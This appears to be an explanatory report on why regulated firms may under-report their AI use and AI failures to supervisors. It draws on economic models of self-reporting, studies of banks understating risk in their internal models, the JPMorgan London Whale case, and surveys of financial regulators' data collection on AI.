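# Why regulated firms may hide AI use and AI failures from their supervisors, and what gets them to report

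## Why a firm might not tell its supervisor

Many firms that use or build artificial intelligence answer to a supervisor, a public authority with continuing oversight of them. Examples include bank examiners, drug and aviation regulators, and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose AI models. A supervisor can inspect firms, demand documents and impose penalties, but it gets most of its information about a firm's AI from the firm, which may be worse off for sharing it. Economists and legal scholars have studied this conflict since the early 1990s, mostly in relation to pollution and corporate crime. Hardly any of their work concerns AI, and there are few direct measurements of firms hiding AI from supervisors, so the case for worrying rests largely on research in neighbouring fields.

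A supervisor needs to know where a firm uses AI, how the firm controls it, and what has gone wrong. AI use means a firm's deployment of AI in its own work or products. For a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), this includes internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company, even one it never releases. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or went beyond the limits its operator had set. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. If a bank's loan-scoring model rejects creditworthy applicants for a month, the bank has had an incident. If a clerk had found the fault in a test before launch, it would have been a near miss, and nobody outside the bank would have had any reason to hear of it.

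Inspection alone will not make up for what firms don't report. Environmental regulators had this problem long before AI. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) cites an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that it had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at just four Texas facilities, which produced between 4 and 7 million pieces of data. No agency could do that from outside. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) gives the common view that firms can audit themselves more cheaply and effectively than regulators can, but fear too often deters them. Supervisors probably depend on firms in the same way for AI, and perhaps more, because a faulty model shows up in logs and test results that the firm holds, without the smell or stain that pollution can leave.

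### Four kinds of silence, and whose silence it is

Under-reporting means telling the supervisor less than the firm knows, or less than it would know had it looked, whether or not this breaks a law. An insurer that uses AI to sort claims could under-report in several ways. It might never test whether the system wrongly rejects older customers, and so have nothing to disclose. It might run the test, find the fault and not report it. It might wait until November to report what its engineers found in March, so that it can report the problem as already fixed. Or it might read its duty to report narrowly. If the rule requires firms to report "malfunctions", its lawyers might conclude that a system that ran as designed, on bad data, did not malfunction.

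These reasons for not reporting look the same to a supervisor while the firm stays silent, but they call for different remedies. A reward for reporting does little to sway a firm that has found nothing to report, and a deadline that starts when a firm discovers a failure gives it a reason to delay discovering one.

People within a firm also differ in what they know and what they stand to gain from reporting. The first person to learn of a fault may be an engineer who expects to be blamed for it, and the firm cannot report what that engineer keeps quiet. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, point out that managers of publicly held companies bear much of the burden of preventing and policing misconduct but do not directly bear the company's liability for it. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit, and who expects to have left before the trouble surfaces,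 can gain from silence even where the company would gain from a report. Conversely, an employee may want to report a fault when the company does not, and the supervisor may learn of it that way. A reduced fine for the company does not directly help either the manager or the employee. Arlen and Kraakman treat incentives for individuals, such as bounties for employees who report, as a supplement to the company's own liability. Otherwise they assume, like most of the theory, that the firm maximises its profit.

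### The basic model

A self-report is a firm's disclosure of a problem before the supervisor has found it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) explains why a firm might make one, and later writers build on that explanation. It starts from a system of enforcement in which chance partly determines which violators are caught.

Each firm can commit an act that benefits it and harms others. Examining a firm has a fixed cost, and the authority cannot afford to examine them all, so it examines a share p and fines those it finds guilty an amount F. In this model, p is also the detection probability, the chance that the supervisor learns of a problem the firm has not reported. A firm that weighs only average outcomes commits the act if its benefit is at least pF. If F is 100 and p is 0.2, the expected fine is 20.

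The authority now offers a certain penalty s, with no examination, to anyone who reports the act. (Kaplow and Shavell instead write r for the reporter's penalty and s for the penalty on those caught.) An offender does at least as well by reporting whenever s is no more than pF, so if s is 20 or slightly less, all offenders report. Deterrence holds because an offender who used to face a one-in-five chance of paying 100 now pays 20 for certain, and the same firms find the act worthwhile as before.

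A made-up example shows what the authority gains from self-reports. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 firms have offended. Without self-reports, the authority examines 200 firms, catches about 20 offenders and collects 2,000 in fines. With self-reports, all 100 offenders pay 20 each, so the authority still collects 2,000. It then needs to examine only a fifth of the other 900 firms, or 180. This saves a modest 20 examinations, but the saving grows with the share of offenders. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

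For a supervisor of AI, the larger gain may be that it now hears of all 100 problems instead of 20. Kaplow and Shavell mention this only in a footnote, noting that learning early of a toxic spill may help limit the damage.

Those 180 examinations will find no guilty firms if the examiners make no mistakes, since every guilty firm has already confessed. Stopping them would still be an error, because a firm with no chance of being caught has no reason to accept any penalty. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best scheme always keeps p above zero. They also list cases where self-reporting saves little or nothing. Processing reports costs money, and where officers watch a whole road for speeding drivers, a few confessions in advance would not let the police post fewer officers.

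Everyone tells the truth in Kaplow and Shavell's model, but they give several reasons why people don't in practice. The discount for confessing may be too small, given the odds of getting caught. Bringing a penalty of 100 down to 20 takes a cut of 80 percent, and they thought that actual reductions were often modest. Some offenders underestimate the odds of getting caught, or do not realise that they have broken a rule. Others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely.

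### What a report costs beyond the penalty

The reporter in this model pays the penalty and goes home. A bank or a drug company has more to worry about. Its report may leak to customers, competitors or lawyers for the people it harmed, and the supervisor, once alerted, may start to look harder at everything else. Adding those costs to the comparison gives a firm that reports if

s + qL + K ≤ p(F + L + K)

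where s is the reporter's penalty, F the penalty if caught, p the detection probability, L the cost of lawsuits and lost reputation, q the chance that a report leaks, and K the cost of closer scrutiny. The left side is the bill for reporting. The right side is the expected bill for silence: with probability p the supervisor finds out, and then the firm pays everything.

Suppose, for illustration, that F = 100, L = 30, K = 12 and p = 0.2. Silence then costs the firm an expected 0.2 × 142, or 28.4. If a report has an even chance of leaking (q = 0.5), reporting costs 15 in expected lawsuits and 12 in scrutiny, before any penalty. The firm will therefore report only if the penalty s is at most 1.4, which requires a discount of almost 99 percent, compared with 80 percent in the basic model. If the chance of a leak is above about 55 percent, even a complete amnesty isn't enough. If the supervisor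 can keep reports confidential and q drops to 0.1, the ceiling on s rises to 13.4. If instead detection improves to p = 0.4, silence costs 56.8, and the ceiling rises to 29.8 when q = 0.5 and 41.8 when q = 0.1.

Rearranging the terms shows why confidentiality matters so much:

s ≤ pF + (p − q)L − (1 − p)K

Potential losses from lawsuits and reputational damage, L, discourage reporting only when a report is more likely to leak (q) than a concealed problem is to be discovered (p). When q is below p, L encourages reporting, because a quiet report is the safer way to keep the matter out of court. Scrutiny, by contrast, discourages reporting whenever K is positive and detection is uncertain.

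The usual remedies lower different terms. A self-reporting credit reduces the penalty for a firm that reported its own violation, which lowers s. A safe harbour protects a firm from specified legal consequences if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt disclosure and repair. It lowers s or part of L, depending on which consequences it covers. Confidential channels lower q. Banks have one in law through the rules on confidential supervisory information, which bar both bank and supervisor from freely disclosing what arises in supervision. De-identification removes from a report anything that would reveal who made it or whom it concerns. It also lowers q, and it can lower K if the supervisor itself cannot tell which firm to visit. Applied to the hard case above, where q is 0.5 and p is 0.2, the remedies compare as follows.

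| Remedy | Term | Change in the example | Highest penalty at which the firm still reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.4 |
| Self-reporting credit, or safe harbour from the penalty | s | s falls towards 0 | 1.4 (the ceiling stays; the penalty drops to meet it) |
| Safe harbour from lawsuits over reported problems | L, for reporters | 30 to 15 | 8.9 |
| Confidential channel or de-identification | q | 0.5 to 0.1 | 13.4 |
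| Promise of no extra scrutiny for reporters | K, for reporters | 12 to 0 | 13.4 |
| Heavier penalty for silence | F | 100 to 200 | 21.4 |
| Stronger detection | p | 0.2 to 0.4 | 29.8 |

The ranking depends on the invented figures, and doubling the detection rate may cost a supervisor far more than keeping reports confidential. The inequality also gives L the same value whether the firm confesses or gets caught, though a cover-up usually harms a reputation more than the original fault does. This makes silence look more attractive than it is. Leaving out the cost of repair, which a report tends to bring forward, has the opposite effect.

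Hiding AI use and hiding AI failures are different problems. A failure carries a penalty and perhaps lawsuits, so credits and confidentiality can encourage a firm to report it. Lawful use carries neither, so a discount on penalties gives the firm no reason to disclose it. A firm that says nothing about the model in its underwriting department mainly avoids K, which covers the questions, the documentation and the delay while examiners satisfy themselves. With s and L at zero and the other figures as before, the firm does better by disclosing only if the penalty for concealment is at least 48. Concealed use also makes later failures harder to find, since a supervisor who does not know that a system exists will not ask how it performs.

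The same arithmetic can explain late reporting. A firm can keep quiet while p is 0.2 and reconsider when an investigator calls and p rises to, say, 0.8. Silence then costs 113.6, and with q still at 0.5 the firm would report if the penalty for doing so were no more than 86.6. If the supervisor still offers full credit at that stage, waiting has cost the firm very little. Kaplow and Shavell similarly conclude that police should offer a large reduction to a person who confesses when they have little evidence and a small one when they have plenty. A narrow reading of the duty lowers F instead. A firm with a respectable legal argument may expect a penalty of 40 if caught, not 100. With p at 0.2, silence then costs 16.4, which is less than reporting would cost even under an amnesty.

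Journalists, as well as the supervisor, can detect what a firm hides. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses game theory to model a high-risk industry without effective formal regulation. AI creators choose between a safe product and an unsafe one that costs less to make, while journalists monitor their choices and inform users, who can refuse the product. Such journalists raise p. In a supervised industry, they might also raise q if they get their stories from the supervisor's files.

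### Choosing not to know

Before a firm decides whether to report a failure, it decides whether to look for one, and that decision is less visible. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed how a company's liability for its employees' crimes affects its incentive to monitor them, and Arlen and Kraakman extended the analysis. Companies are ordinarily strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. Under that rule, monitoring saves a company money by deterring some misconduct, but costs it money by making the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. Arlen and Kraakman call the second result a perverse effect, and it can outweigh the savings from deterrence.

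Suppose a company's employees commit ten violations a year, and the supervisor learns of one in ten and fines the company 100 for each one it learns of. The company expects to pay 100 a year. It then installs a monitoring system that prevents three of the violations, but its records raise the supervisor's chance of learning about each of the other seven to three in ten. The company now expects to pay 210 a year in fines, plus the price of the system, even though it has reduced violations as society wanted.

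Larger fines alone do not solve this, because they apply to the violations that monitoring exposes. Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties that are reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. These firms would still owe a substantial amount, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. Arlen and Kraakman oppose an amnesty because a firm that does not pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it or to scale back a dangerous line of business. The little field evidence available on this point supports their view. Guerrero and Innes compared American states from 1989 to 2003 and found that limited immunity for self-audited violations tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

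Employees may doubt management's threats to investigate and report misconduct, because doing so after the fact brings the company mostly expense. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a legal duty to investigate and report makes these threats believable in a way that strict liability cannot.

Pfaff and Sanchirico consider a firm with no misbehaving employee. The firm does not know whether it is causing harm, and it cannot fix a problem it has not found. This seems closer to the position of a company running an AI system whose errors nobody intended. Their main example is the Coors brewery in Golden, Colorado. During a costly environmental review of its own, Coors discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations that, according to Pfaff and Sanchirico, it would never otherwise have known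 about.

In Pfaff and Sanchirico's numerical example, the chance of detection is 30 percent for a firm that has investigated itself and 15 percent for one that has not, because an investigation leaves a paper trail and people who might talk. If the harm is 100, the fine must be about 333 to make a firm that knows of the harm treat it as its own loss, since 30 percent of 333 is about 100. But a firm that never investigated then expects to pay only 50. If the repair would cost 60, it is worth making, but the firm would rather stay ignorant and expect to pay 50, even if investigating is free. If the repair would cost 150, it is not worth making, and investigating only doubles the expected fine from 50 to 100. Businesses had complained mainly about the second case, in which a firm creates evidence against itself. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that the first case matters too, because a firm undervalues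 the discoveries it ought to act on.

Their ideal remedy is to fine a firm that did not investigate about twice as much as one that did, so that both kinds of firm expect to pay exactly the harm. A supervisor can seldom see whether a firm investigated, so they look for visible evidence, such as how the firm was caught. Suppose that 70 percent of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with a revealing document, against 20 percent of the others. Then a fine of one and a third times the harm where there is a document, and eight times the harm where there is none, achieves the same result. (The article gives the lower multiple as one-third, but the sums only work at one and a third.) For an AI firm, the revealing document might be an internal test report, which would reduce the fine under this scheme if it came to light.

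They also propose what they call inverse negligence, an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have repaired had it known. Criminal law commonly treats an offence as worse if the offender knew, whereas this rule penalises the firm for not knowing. The rule is hard to apply because the supervisor must judge what the repair would have cost and whether the firm would have paid for it.

### When the supervisor acts on what it hears

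The report itself is a third trace of investigation, because a firm must find a problem before it can disclose one. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that lower fines for firms that disclose can restore the incentive to look if reports are truthful, but they doubt that firms will report truthfully. A firm may disclose its smaller harms in the hope that the agency will then leave the serious ones alone, or even invent a moderate violation to mislead inspectors.

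Kaplow and Shavell encountered part of this problem. In a version of their model with many grades of harm, the authority still examines firms that report lesser acts, with a probability that falls as the reported harm rises and reaches zero only for the gravest. Otherwise, a firm that had done something terrible would report something small. But this means an honest firm with a minor fault also faces possible examination, which makes K positive in the inequality and discourages reporting. A supervisor that wants to hear about near misses involving AI would face this trade-off constantly, since near misses are by definition at the low end of reported harm.

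Supervisors may also reward a firm for reporting by scrutinizing it less, which makes K negative. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) models an agency that sorts firms into a good group, which it inspects rarely, and a target group, which it inspects often. A firm in the target group can return to the good group through a clean inspection or by disclosing an accidental violation, such as a leaking tank. Deliberate violations, such as sending hazardous waste to an ordinary landfill, do not qualify for disclosure. In one numerical example, the agency inspects 5 percent of the good group and 25 percent of the target group in each period. The penalty for an accidental violation is 100 if the firm discloses it and 10,000 if the agency detects it. Disclosure also gives a firm in the target group an 80 percent chance of returning to the good group, compared with 20 percent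 after a clean inspection.

Under those terms, more firms audit themselves and more disclose. Some that disclose accidents also comply better, because disclosure helps only if inspectors don't also catch the firm in a deliberate violation. Others disclose instead of complying. Disclosing a leak to get out of the target group costs less than ending illegal dumping, and firms in the good group can take more chances once they know they can easily return to it. In Stafford's model, this substitution occurs only over a narrow range of costs, but nobody knows how many real firms fall within that range.

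Other theorists, whose work Stafford reviews, disagree about the net effect. Robert Innes found that firms that report spend less on evading detection and repair damage promptly, while silent firms repair it only when caught. Anthony Heyes found that a lower penalty for firms that report can make firms less careful in the first place. In Lana Friesen's model, some firms repair the problems they find but tell nobody, even though the regulator does not inspect firms that disclose.

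Almost all of these models assume many small competitors, which is a poor description of frontier AI. Rablen and Samuel (2021), in *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, instead model a few large firms. In their model, self-reporting still leaves society better off because the regulator saves on audits. Whether it also increases compliance depends on how concentrated the market is, and the direction of that effect depends on whether the cost of an audit is fixed or grows with the size of the firm.

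The number of reports a supervisor receives is weak evidence of how well it is doing. In Stafford's model, a higher fine for undisclosed accidents can lead more firms to look for and repair problems while fewer firms report.

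## Banks that understated risk through their own models

Supervisors can rarely compare what a firm told them with what the firm knew. Banking is a partial exception, because large banks give their supervisors numerical forecasts of their own losses, which can later be checked against actual losses. Economists have used these records to measure how much banks understate their risk, and when. Most of the banks' models are ordinary statistical models that would not count as AI today, but a bank reporting on its risk model is in much the same position as a firm reporting on its AI. The bank built the model, knows it better than anyone else, and saves money if the results look reassuring.

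### How a lower forecast saves money

A bank funds its lending with deposits, other borrowing and its shareholders' money. The shareholders' money, called capital, absorbs losses first. Supervisors require a minimum amount of capital, and banks tend to regard it as expensive. The Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on common standards, set the first international minimum in 1988. Its rules sorted assets into a few broad groups and required the same capital for a loan to a risky company as for a loan to a safe one, 8 percent of the amount lent. A bank could therefore earn more interest by lending to the risky company without needing more capital.

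The Committee responded by letting banks measure risk themselves, first for trading in 1996 and then for loans under the Basel II rules, which reached Germany in 2007. For each borrower, a bank estimates the probability of default within the next year (PD), and a formula converts the PD into a capital requirement. Supervisors must approve the models, but there is a lot to check. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks have more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. Under the formula, an unsecured loan of €100 requires €5.19 of capital if the PD is 0.38 percent and €6.09 if it is 0.54 percent. A bank that reports a PD of 0.38 percent when the true PD is 0.54 percent is therefore required to hold about 15 percent less capital.

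Banks report value-at-risk (VaR) for their trading, which is the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. The capital requirement is roughly the average VaR, multiplied by the square root of 10 to cover ten days and then by at least 3. Suppose a bank's true one-day VaR is $50 million. Its ten-day VaR is about $158 million, so with a multiplier of 3 it needs $474 million of capital. If it reports a VaR 20 percent too low, it needs only $379 million.

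Supervisors check VaR by counting exceptions, the days on which a bank loses more than the VaR it reported. The multiplier stays at 3 for up to four exceptions in a year, then rises with further exceptions until it reaches 4 at ten. If daily results follow a bell curve, understating VaR by 20 percent raises the expected number of exceptions from 2.5 a year to about 8, for which the Basel schedule sets a multiplier of 3.75. Since 3.75 × 0.8 = 3, the requirement goes back to $474 million. The higher multiplier cancels the saving from then on, but the bank keeps what it saved before the multiplier rose. Any further deterrent has to come from the extra scrutiny that exceptions bring.

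### Losses that exceeded the forecast

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected value-at-risk (VaR) figures and exceptions, the days when losses exceeded VaR, from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Their main sample has 497 observations, each for one bank in one quarter, between 2002 and 2013. Counting exceptions distinguishes a bank that under-reports its risk from one that takes more risk. A bank that takes bigger bets should report a higher VaR, and its losses should still exceed that VaR on one day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter.

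The actual average was 0.54 exceptions a quarter, but it rose from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Exceptions also rose after a bank lost capital. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, over twice the sample average. Begley and colleagues estimate that such a bank was understating its VaR by about 20 percent. The link was stronger during the crisis, when supervisors most needed reliable reports. In the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same drop in capital was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

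The link between low capital and bad forecasts could also have an innocent explanation, since a bank caught unprepared by the 2008 crisis would have had both. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average, which removes lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, which removes shocks that hit all banks alike. These comparisons don't rule out that a particular bank's model got worse just as its capital fell.

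They tested for this using the rule on exceptions. A bank with four or fewer exceptions in a year is in the green zone. A bank with five to nine is in the yellow zone and must convince the supervisor that its model is sound. A bank headed for the yellow zone expects that scrutiny anyway, so it has less to lose from another exception. (In the reporting inequality of the previous section, it will incur K whatever it does.) If banks report strategically, exceptions should jump at the threshold, but the quality of their models should not. Banks expecting to be in the yellow zone had 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for those in the green zone.

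But only 24 observations fall in that yellow group, and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a bad model or be having a bad year. Comparing only banks with between two and seven recent exceptions still gives 2.48 against 0.50, which strengthens this evidence, but it is still the weaker part of their case. They also found that reported VaR followed past market volatility less closely when a bank had little capital. Banks choose the volatility assumptions in their models, so this may show how they under-reported risk.

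In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm weighs a penalty now against a larger one later if it is caught, and money is worth the same at both times. But a bank short of capital in a crisis may prefer a lower capital requirement today, even if it faces a higher one next year, when it can raise capital more cheaply. A penalty that deters the bank in good years may therefore be too small in a crisis.

### The same borrower, reported two ways

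Loans allow a more direct test, because several banks often lend to the same company and should roughly agree on its probability of default (PD). Germany's move to Basel II gave Behn and colleagues an unusually good comparison. Of the 1,603 German banks in their sample, 45 applied to use their own models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so a bank could have to report PDs both for loans where they determined its capital and for loans where they did not yet affect it.

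Between 2008 and 2012, banks reported an average probability of default (PD) of 1.8 percent for loans where the PD counted towards capital requirements and 2.6 percent for loans where it did not. Actual default rates were higher in the first group, at 2.1 to 3.0 percent a year compared with 1.9 to 2.6 percent in the second. When Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year, the PDs that counted towards capital requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not.

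Behn and colleagues' best evidence that this was more than honest error comes from interest rates. The banks charged an average of 8.8 percent on the loans they reported as safer and 7.9 percent on the others, and the difference persisted for loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its low default probabilities would have had little reason to charge more. The researchers had to infer the interest rates from repayment and company accounts, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. The default probabilities in that part followed the same pattern as in the full sample.

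Among loans whose PDs counted toward capital requirements, banks with less capital reported lower PDs for the same company in the same year, as would be expected if they were understating risk strategically. So did banks that depended more on lending for their income. The understatement was largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest, where a small cut in PD reduces required capital the most.

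| Reported PD | Actual default rate compared with reported PD | Capital per €100 unsecured, using reported PDs | Capital per €100 unsecured, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.5 | €14.3 |

Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because sorting loans by reported probability of default puts the accidental underestimates in the lowest group. But they would not explain why overall defaults exceeded the forecasts in all five years, including the recovery after 2009. Behn and colleagues calculate that, based on actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital for these loans.

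The bias came from new loans. Banks did not lower the default probabilities of existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But for loans made in the year after the reform, their estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suspect that banks became less inclined to enter unfavourable impressions of a borrower into the model, and they say explicitly that their paper is not about outright fraud. The approved models were even slightly better than the others at telling which borrowers would default, so a supervisor who tested only whether a model ranked borrowers correctly would have passed them.

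Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found a similar pattern among banks operating in the United States. They used syndicated loans, in which several banks share one loan. A 2014 draft, *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's PD estimate was from the median of the banks reporting on it. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above.

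Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default (PDs). For each percentage point less in its main capital ratio, a bank's PDs were about 0.07 points lower relative to the median. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point, enough to change the capital needed for a typical loan by about a third. The lower PDs are unlikely to have caused the lower capital ratios, because reporting lower PDs makes a bank's capital ratio look higher.

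Plosser and Santos found evidence against two innocent explanations, incompetence and sincere optimism. Incompetent banks should make errors in both directions, but these errors were mostly in one direction. Optimism among banks with little capital would not easily explain why the same bank reported lower probabilities of default (PDs) when its own capital was lower, or why the bias was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The PDs of banks with little capital also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of their reports, though this test covered only eight banks.

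Plosser and Santos show that some banks reported less risk than others, but not which banks were right, because they did not compare the banks' default probabilities (PDs) with actual defaults. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their capital. The American and German studies also conflict over which borrowers' PDs are more biased. Both cite the shape of the capital formula, but Plosser and Santos expected, and found, more bias among risky borrowers, where a bank must cut a PD further to save the same amount of capital. If strategic underreporting can explain either pattern, then finding one of them is not strong evidence that it occurred.

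### A challenge from newer data

Researchers disagree about whether US banks set their loan risk estimates strategically. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks assigned substantially different probabilities of default to the same loans, but that only a few were systematically high or low.

*Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) disputes the link with capital more directly. It uses confidential Federal Reserve data on syndicated loans, where the highest and lowest probabilities of default (PDs) that banks reported for the same borrower typically differed by about 0.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the typical PD. Banks close to their regulatory capital minimum did not report lower PDs than banks with capital well above it. Jin and colleagues also estimated how each bank usually converts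 a borrower's profits, debts and size into a PD. Banks with more capital above the minimum deviated further from their usual formula, the opposite of what would be expected if banks were understating PDs to save capital.

Jin and colleagues conclude that banks disagree mainly because they have different models and different private knowledge of borrowers. Loans on which banks disagreed more carried higher interest rates, and the more pessimistic banks were more likely to leave the syndicate later, so the banks' estimates of default probability seem to reflect what they actually believed. Jin and colleagues do not rule out bias, however, and cite 2025 work by Owens and Sokolowski that found some banks' ratings were more optimistic than those of outside agencies.

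The incentive to understate risk may have weakened. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest US banks must also meet a capital minimum calculated with fixed risk weights. When that minimum is higher than the one based on their own models, a lower estimated probability of default (PD) does not reduce the capital they need. This could explain why the newer findings differ from the older ones, though Jin and colleagues do not test it. The US evidence on loans is therefore unsettled. The German evidence is stronger because it comes from comparing PDs that affected capital with PDs that did not, and checking both against actual defaults.

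### The London Whale

In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The London office of a unit that invested the bank's spare deposits made the trades, which were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a staff report from the US Senate's investigations subcommittee, examined the affair.

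In January 2012 the unit went over its VaR limit. At the end of that month it switched to a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach. The unit then used the extra room under the limit to take on more risk. In May the bank went back to the old model.

Here too, error and motive are hard to separate. The bank's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. This error alone probably halved the model's measure of volatility. The mistake was genuine, but it also gave a unit that was over its limit the result it wanted, and few people in that position would look for the flaw.

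The misreporting of losses was less ambiguous. According to Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, the Senate investigators found that managers pressed traders to calculate losses in a more flattering way, which made the losses look about $660 million smaller over several months. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the subcommittee found the bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public.

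The bank's main supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Mother Jones reported that the bank had sent the OCC documents showing that it had broken its own risk limits hundreds of times. But OCC officials told the Senate that they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they thought riskier, and one agreed that the new risk measure should have been a red flag. The examiners also lacked a candid account of how big the trades were and how much they were losing. They learned the scale of the problem in April 2012, when newspapers wrote about it. Examinations are confidential, so the bank could have told the examiners earlier without telling the market.

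In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to four authorities: $300 million to the OCC, $200 million each to the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and £137.6 million to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. It paid another $100 million to the US derivatives regulator that October. The penalties totaled about a sixth of the trading loss. The British fine was partly for failing to be open with the regulator, but most of the total was for poor controls, careless trading and misstated losses, so the amount for lack of openness cannot be separated out. Shareholders paid the penalties, rather than the managers and traders who had known most about the losses.

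### From declared models to undeclared AI

Researchers could measure under-reporting in these cases because the banks had declared their models and made numerical forecasts. If a bank's staff use an AI tool to assess borrowers and never tell the supervisor, researchers have no forecast to compare with the defaults, and a bad loan looks like ordinary bad judgment. The German figure of 22 to 29 percent is therefore relevant to firms that declare an AI system and then report on how well it works, but it cannot be used to estimate how many firms hide their use of AI.

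Those firms probably have the same incentive wherever a worse result would cost them more. An insurer might have to suspend a claims system if its error rate passes a limit, and a frontier developer might have to add safeguards if its own tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. Both choose which tests to run and how to score them, much as banks choose their volatility assumptions, so they could get a flattering figure without anyone falsifying it.

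Checking the figure would be harder than in banking. Banks can check a trading desk's VaR about 250 times a year, once each trading day, but serious AI incidents may be too rare to reveal a firm's error in time. Comparing firms is more promising. Plosser and Santos note that British supervisors once asked banks to rate the same hypothetical set of loans and found that their answers differed. A supervisor could likewise give several firms the same test cases for their AI systems, if it knew which firms had them.

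## Banks' AI use and the confidential channel to examiners

Most financial supervisors do not collect the information needed for such a comparison. The widest evidence comes from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell them AI, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. About 120 of the authorities answered questions about the data they collect.

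| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plan to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Bias or discrimination by AI | 5% | 36% | 59% |

The survey was voluntary and spread through partner organisations and LinkedIn, so authorities with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. If so, the true share of authorities that collect data is below 24 percent. Three in five respondents came from emerging and developing economies and only two respondents came from North America, which makes the survey a poor guide to American practice.

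Firms seemed unsure which rules applied to them. Of 333 firms, 216 said both AI-specific and financial rules applied to their AI, and 193 said they were not currently subject to any requirements on it. At least 76 must have chosen both answers, so either the firms were confused or the question was unclear.

British supervisors do ask firms about AI. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms behave, published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Some 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024, though the regulators cautioned that the two surveys had different respondents and scope. Firms that wanted to keep quiet about their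 AI could ignore the survey, because this one was voluntary too, as Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) noted while urging firms to take part.

*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) shows that almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while ten firms accounted for 43 percent of the total. Much of that gap must come from firm size, but some may come from how firms count, since one firm could report a single "customer service system" where another would report twelve tools. Firms rated 7 percent of their systems as highly material, down from 16 percent in 2024. The number of highly material systems rose, however, so the share probably fell because firms added many minor tools, not because they played down the important ones.

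American evidence is more limited. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed seven federal financial regulators but only four banks and other deposit-takers for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It warned against generalising from the interviews. It found that regulators mostly oversee AI through existing laws and ordinary risk-based examinations.

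These surveys show that supervisors lack data on AI, often because they have not asked for any, but not that firms conceal it. A bank has not hidden its chatbots if nobody has asked about them. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a Reuters report from June, says that American examiners now ask about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and document requests for examiners to use. Once an examiner has asked for a list of AI systems, a bank that knowingly leaves one off is under-reporting.

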